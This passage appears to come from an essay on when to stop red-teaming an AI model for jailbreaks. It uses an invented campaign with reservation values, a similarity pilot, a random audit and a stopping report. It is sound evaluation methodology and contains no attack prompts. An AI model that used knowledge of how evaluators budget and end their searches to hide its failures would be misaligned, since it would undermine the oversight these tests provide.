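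The estimates for scams and medicines are uncertain, so the evaluator treats each as if it came from 50 earlier tests with one failure. After n clean tests, the estimated chance of failure is 1/(50 + n), and each clean test lowers the reservation value by $2. For home addresses, the developer has changed nothing since the previous version, so the evaluator treats the 2% chance as known.

### The pilot

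The new version fails too rarely to show whether its failures cluster, so the evaluator runs the pilot on the previous version, which failed on 20% of the prompts about scams and medicines. If the two prompts in a pair are unrelated, the chance that exactly one fails is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, or 16 pairs in 50 on average. Fewer such pairs suggest correlation. With 3, the correlation is 1 − 3/16 = 0.81.

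| Distance | Scams: pairs that disagree, out of 50 | Correlation | Medicines: pairs that disagree, out of 50 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.81 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.56 | 15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.06 | 16 | 0 |

Some pairs disagree only because of random variation in the 20 responses. The evaluator doesn't correct for this here, because the aim is to predict the result of another test, which will have the same kind of variation.

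The pilot uses 600 tests, 300 for each family, so it would make no sense for home addresses, where finding a failure takes only 50 tests on average.

The evaluator fixes the pass mark before seeing the results. The 4,000 scam prompts form 400 clusters. Prompts in the same cluster are within 0.05 of each other, and most clusters are at least 0.6 apart, so results from different clusters are nearly independent. If one prompt from each cluster comes back clean, the estimated failure rate is 1/450. For an untested prompt whose result has a correlation of ρ with that of a clean neighbour, the chance of failure is lower by a factor of 1 − ρ. The evaluator can leave scams for home addresses once the reservation value is at most $500:

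5,000 − 2 × 450/(1 − ρ) ≤ 500, which requires ρ ≥ 0.8

Scams pass narrowly and medicines clearly fail. With only 50 pairs, a 95% interval around the 3 disagreements gives a correlation anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.96, so the evaluator needs a further check before relying on the scam result.

### The search

The evaluator starts with scams, which have the highest reservation value, and tests one prompt from each of the 400 clusters. All 400 prompts are clean. The chance that an untested scam prompt fails is now 3/16 of 1/450, or 1 in 2,400. Finding a failure would cost $4,800 on average, and the reservation value drops to $200. Without the similarity assumption, the evaluator would have needed 2,200 clean tests to bring the reservation value down to $500.

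The evaluator tests medicines next, at a reservation value of $1,700. Because this family failed the pilot, the evaluator draws its prompts at random and gives no credit for closeness. After 600 clean prompts, the reservation value is 1,800 − 2 × 650 = $500. The 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of such prompts fail detectably, meaning that a harmful response appears within 20 tries and the judge flags it. A prompt with a 10% harm probability produces at least one harmful response in 20 tries 88% of the time, but one with a 1% harm probability does so only 18% of the time.

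The reservation value for medicines has now fallen to that of home addresses, so the evaluator switches to addresses and finds a failure worth $600 on the 60th test. The search stops because $600 exceeds all the remaining reservation values, which are $500 for medicines and addresses, $200 for scams and −$1.60 for insults. The search has used 1,660 tests, including the pilot, and the evaluator has set aside 200 of the remaining 340 for an audit.

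### The random audit

The weakest part of this stop is the 3,600 scam prompts that the evaluator left untested because each has a clean neighbour. To check them, the evaluator has a computer choose 200 at random and tests them in the same way. If 1% of them fail detectably, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 18%.

By the evaluator's estimates, the audit loses about $33 on average. A failure on scams would improve on the best find by $4,400, which makes each audit test worth $1.83 on average, but each test costs $2. These estimates depend on the correlation that the audit is meant to check, and $33 is a small price for a check that doesn't assume that correlation.

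If even one audited prompt fails, the evaluator rejects the similarity assumption for scams. The developer delays the release and repairs the failure, and the search reopens in that family without any discount for similarity. One failure among the 600 scam prompts tested, combined with the original estimate, would put the failure rate at 2/650 and the reservation value at $4,350, far above that of any other family. If the estimate of 1 in 2,400 is right, there is an 8% chance of a failure among 200 prompts, so this rule will sometimes reopen a properly finished search. Given how uncertain the pilot was, that seems better than leaving an unfinished search closed.

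In this campaign all 200 audit tests come back clean, which limits the failure rate among the untested scam prompts to 1.5% at 95% confidence. This result is weaker evidence for the similarity assumption. Even if similar prompts were no more likely than others to give the same result, 400 clean tests would suggest a low failure rate, and the audit would still come back clean about 69% of the time.

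### Changing the assumptions

The evaluator then repeats the stopping decision with different inputs. The pilot's correlation of 0.81 at a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a length-scale of 0.24. Halving the length-scale squares the correlation, reducing it to 0.66.

Severity needs an even wider range. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed framework for how severe a jailbreak is. Its own proposal has four parts: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Two reasonable people could well differ by a factor of ten on the dollar value of a failure.

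| Conclusion | As planned | Half the length-scale | Ten times the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best find | $600 | $600 | $6,000 |
| Stop testing scams | Yes ($200) | **No** ($2,352) | **No** ($45,200) |
| Stop testing medicines | Yes ($500) | Yes ($500) | **No** ($16,700) |
| Leave insults untested | Yes (−$1.60) | Yes (−$1.60) | Yes ($100) |
| At most 0.5% of medicine prompts fail detectably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

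The amounts in brackets are reservation values before the audit. A family stays closed only if this value is no higher than the best find.

The decision to stop testing scams doesn't hold if the length-scale is below about 0.22, which is only slightly less than the pilot's estimate. Testing a second prompt from each cluster would make the decision safer, but that takes another 400 tests and only 140 remain. The evaluator has to ask for a larger budget or report that the decision depends on the length-scale.

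For medicines, each extra $100 of severity justifies 50 more clean tests. An error of a few hundred dollars therefore matters little, but a tenfold error would require 5,950 clean tests instead of 600. The 0.5% limit is the same in every column because its formula uses neither severity nor the length-scale, so someone who rejects all the evaluator's dollar figures can still use it.

### Signs of stopping wrongly

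A late failure close to a prompt that tested clean is the most direct warning that the evaluator assumed too high a correlation. Suppose a user reports a harmful answer to a scam prompt within 0.05 of a clean one. The evaluator had put the chance of that at 1 in 2,400 per prompt. With thousands of users, one report might be bad luck, but several among the first few hundred prompts would mean that the assumed correlation is far too high. A similar report in the medicines family would be less surprising, because the evaluator assumed nothing about neighbouring prompts there.

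Another warning sign is a fitted length-scale that keeps growing as clean results come in, a problem Karvonen and Oates described. If it rose from 0.24 to 1 during the search, each clean test would count as evidence about prompts more than four times as far away. The evaluator should keep the pilot's value fixed and treat any upward drift in the fitted value as a reason to distrust the decision to stop.

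High costs can also stop a search before it has produced any evidence. If a pharmacist had to read all 20 answers in every medicines test, at $4 per answer, each test would cost $81.40 and find $36 worth of failures on average, so the evaluator would never run one. The report should therefore give the number of tests for every closed family, and list separately any runs that reached a token or time limit.

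### The stopping report

The evaluator's report should let a reader check the decision and see when it no longer applies. AISI built something similar into optstop, which records each stopping decision together with its reason. For the invented campaign, the report could be as short as this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, date, system prompt and safeguards in use |
| Search space | 4,000 scam prompts in 400 clusters; random samples of prompts about medicines and home addresses; insults not tested |
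| Test and failure | 20 responses per prompt; a failure needs one harmful response confirmed by a person |
| Distance measure | Cosine distance, with the name and version of the encoder |
| Severity and cost | $5,000, $1,800, $600 and $20 per failure; $2 per test |
| Pilot | Run on the previous version; correlation at distance 0.05 was 0.81 for scams (pass) and 0.25 for medicines (fail) |
| Tests and finds | Scams 400, none; medicines 600, none; addresses 60, one |
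| Audit | 200 random untested scam prompts, none failed; at most 1.5% fail detectably |
| Reason for stopping | The best find, $600, exceeds every remaining reservation value; 140 tests unspent |
| Most fragile assumption | The stop on scams needs a length-scale above about 0.22 |
| What reopens the search | A new model version, a change to the safeguards or system prompt, a failure close to a clean scam prompt, a new attack technique, a much cheaper test or a higher severity |

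Repairing the leaked address also produces a new version, so the evaluator should at least rerun a random sample from each family afterwards.

New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* ten weeks later, on November 9. An evaluator can't assume that a newer model is at least as good on every prompt, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will become able to do, although fairly short runs were enough to tell successive generations apart.

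The evaluator can reuse the prompts, clusters, costs and severities, and the old results can serve as starting estimates for the new odds. OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks against each new model, which is a sensible first check but can only catch attacks someone has already found. The pilot's correlation is harder to reuse because it came from a version that is now two releases old. The evaluator should repeat the pilot if the latest version fails often enough to measure, and otherwise spend more of the budget on the random audit.

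Evaluators who are unsure about the whole procedure can try it without acting on it, as Pilditch did with optstop. They could run their next fixed-budget red-teaming campaign in full, note where the reservation-value stopping rule would have ended the search, and count the failures found after that point.
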